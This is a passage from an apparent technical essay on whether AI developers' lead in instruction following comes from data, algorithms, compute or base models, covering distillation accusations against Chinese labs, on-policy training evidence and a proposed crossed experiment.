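Other accusations followed. Deccan Chronicle's *China Says US Accusations of AI Theft Are 'Groundless'* (2026) reports that the US cyber defence agency accused companies including DeepSeek and Moonshot of industrial-scale distillation. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar claim against Moonshot at the end of September.

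The accused developers have said little, and had not responded by 20 July 2026, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології*. The Chinese government replied in September. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, quote the commerce ministry as calling the US claims groundless and distillation a common, neutral technique. These two points are not fully consistent, since the second defends the practice without denying it.

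Outside researchers have been sceptical of the claims against Kimi K3 in particular. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that in July, before OpenAI's accusation, several cited a lack of evidence and some cited the model's technical innovations. Anthropic described but did not publish the account metadata behind its own claims, and it cites distillation as a reason for export controls it already supported.

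Even if every accusation is true, distillation explains little about which models follow instructions best. MiniMax-M2.7 beat Claude models on IFBench but was far behind them at following skill files. A model that had mainly copied Claude's way of following instructions should have shown roughly the opposite pattern. However, Anthropic doesn't name the model that MiniMax was training, so it may not have been M2.7.

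Lambert also doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), he argues that a company can't distil the environments in which agents practise, the infrastructure to run them or the methods for mixing them. He adds that American data companies have begun selling to Chinese laboratories, and may be selling them the same environments that leading American laboratories use. If so, the gap in bought data may be closing too.

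### The case for algorithms, compute and base models

The best evidence that a lead comes from algorithms is the advantage of on-policy training, where the model learns from answers it has just written. On IFEval, Apertus scored about 6 points higher with online DPO than with offline DPO, and Tülu 3 scored 9 or 10 points higher with GRPO than with DPO. Merging specialist models by distillation is also on-policy.

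This kind of distillation could give a developer an advantage that others can't copy through a chat service. It requires the teacher's probability for each token of the student's answer, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide. A company can get these probabilities from its own specialist models.

But these methods are public, and open-weight developers introduced some of the most important ones. GRPO came from DeepSeek and multi-teacher distillation from Xiaomi. In his Cornell lecture, Lambert says that OpenAI's latest GPT models also use multi-teacher distillation. If closed developers do have better algorithms, their advantage must come from details they haven't published, such as how they balance hundreds of kinds of task in one run.

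Computing power is a separate cause of a lead, and people easily mistake its effect for that of data or algorithms. Lambert's lecture includes a Microsoft chart of a million training attempts from one day of a production run. Instruction-following attempts took a median of two minutes and one turn, while software engineering attempts took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Training a model to follow constraints therefore takes little compute, as Amazon's 90 training steps also suggest, but training it on long agent tasks takes a lot. A company with more compute could lead on agent work using the same tasks and algorithm as its rivals.

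The base model can also matter more than both the data and the algorithm. The IFBench developers applied the same reinforcement learning to different base models, and Llama 3.1 8B finished nearly 18 points ahead of OLMo 2 on IFEval. That gap is larger than any difference between algorithms described above, and any comparison between two companies' products would also include differences between their base models.

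GLM-5.3 is useful because it removes this last cause. Its developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, states in the model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. The score rose from 4.6 to 28.3 on Terminal Bench 3.0, which tests work in a computer's command line, and from 26.2 to 48.2 on AutomationBench.

The model card includes no test of instruction following, but when Goldstein and colleagues tested GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on constraints that apply to a whole document, GLM-5.3 did worse. Post-training alone can evidently improve one skill while weakening another.

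We can't tell whether GLM-5.3's gains came from data or algorithms. Z.ai attributes them to more environments, more varied tasks and more compute, but it changed all three at once. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Z.ai has not disclosed the model's specific training data.

Some of the apparent difference in quality between training recipes may also come from release schedules. Lambert thinks Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If so, a comparison of public models sets a newer open-weight model against an older closed one.

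### Why the two causes blur

The crossed experiment requires changing the data without changing the algorithm, which isn't possible in on-policy training. Offline and online DPO use the same loss and differ mainly in who wrote the answers and when. Apertus's gain of 6 points comes mostly from the algorithm if "data" means the prompts and the source of the labels, but from the data if "data" means the text that the model trains on.

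Verifiers are just as hard to classify. A collection of them looks like data, because someone has to write the code that counts the council summary's sentences, much as someone has to write a demonstration. During reinforcement learning, the same code computes the reward, which is part of the algorithm. In Apertus, constraint checkers first filtered the answers for instruction tuning and later rewarded the policy. A better checker would have improved both stages, and comparing the stages would not have revealed the checker's contribution.

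Rubrics add a judge model, whose training matters as much as the criteria. The reward models of 2024 raise a similar problem. Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, keeping the preference labels and PPO the same. The larger model improved the training signal, and the policy's score on school mathematics rose from 53% to 58%, though its AlpacaEval 2 score barely moved.

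Distillation lets one developer benefit from another's algorithm through data. Suppose a closed developer uses a better form of reinforcement learning to teach its model to respect word limits, and a second developer then trains on that model's answers with ordinary instruction tuning. The second model improves because of its training data, but that data is good because of the first developer's algorithm.

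Researchers could remove part of this confusion by recording every answer that GRPO samples during an on-policy run, along with its reward, and then training a fresh copy of the starting model on those answers with offline DPO. If the copy did as well as the GRPO model, the answers would explain GRPO's advantage. If it did worse, the advantage would come from how GRPO uses the answers or from their timing, because each answer reflected the GRPO model's weaknesses at that moment.

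### What would settle the question

A closed developer could answer much of the question without releasing its data or code. It could train a fully open base model, such as Olmo 3, with each combination of two datasets (Tülu 3's and its own) and two algorithms (a public implementation of GRPO and its private one), then publish the four scores. Outsiders could check at least one score by repeating the run that used the public data and the public algorithm.

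Each of the four runs should get the same compute and its own tuning, since an algorithm that engineers have adjusted to one dataset will look better on it. Repeating each combination several times would show how much the scores vary by chance. The test should use new constraints and measure the quality of the answers separately. It should also include agent tasks with long documents, because closed models lead there and results on comma bans would not measure that lead. A test of a thousand prompts or more would make an interaction of 8 points fairly easy to detect.

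One such experiment would still cover only one base model and one pair of datasets. Its result may not generalize, since Apertus's results differed between 8 and 70 billion parameters.

Disclosure would also help, though it can't replace the experiment. The most useful facts would be the score after each stage, the compute used in each stage, and how much of the data came from users, paid experts and other companies' models. Apertus already publishes its stage checkpoints, data and code. Z.ai could come close to a crossed experiment on its own by training GLM-5.2 on the old tasks with as much compute as it spent on GLM-5.3. That would at least separate the effect of the new tasks from the effect of the extra training.
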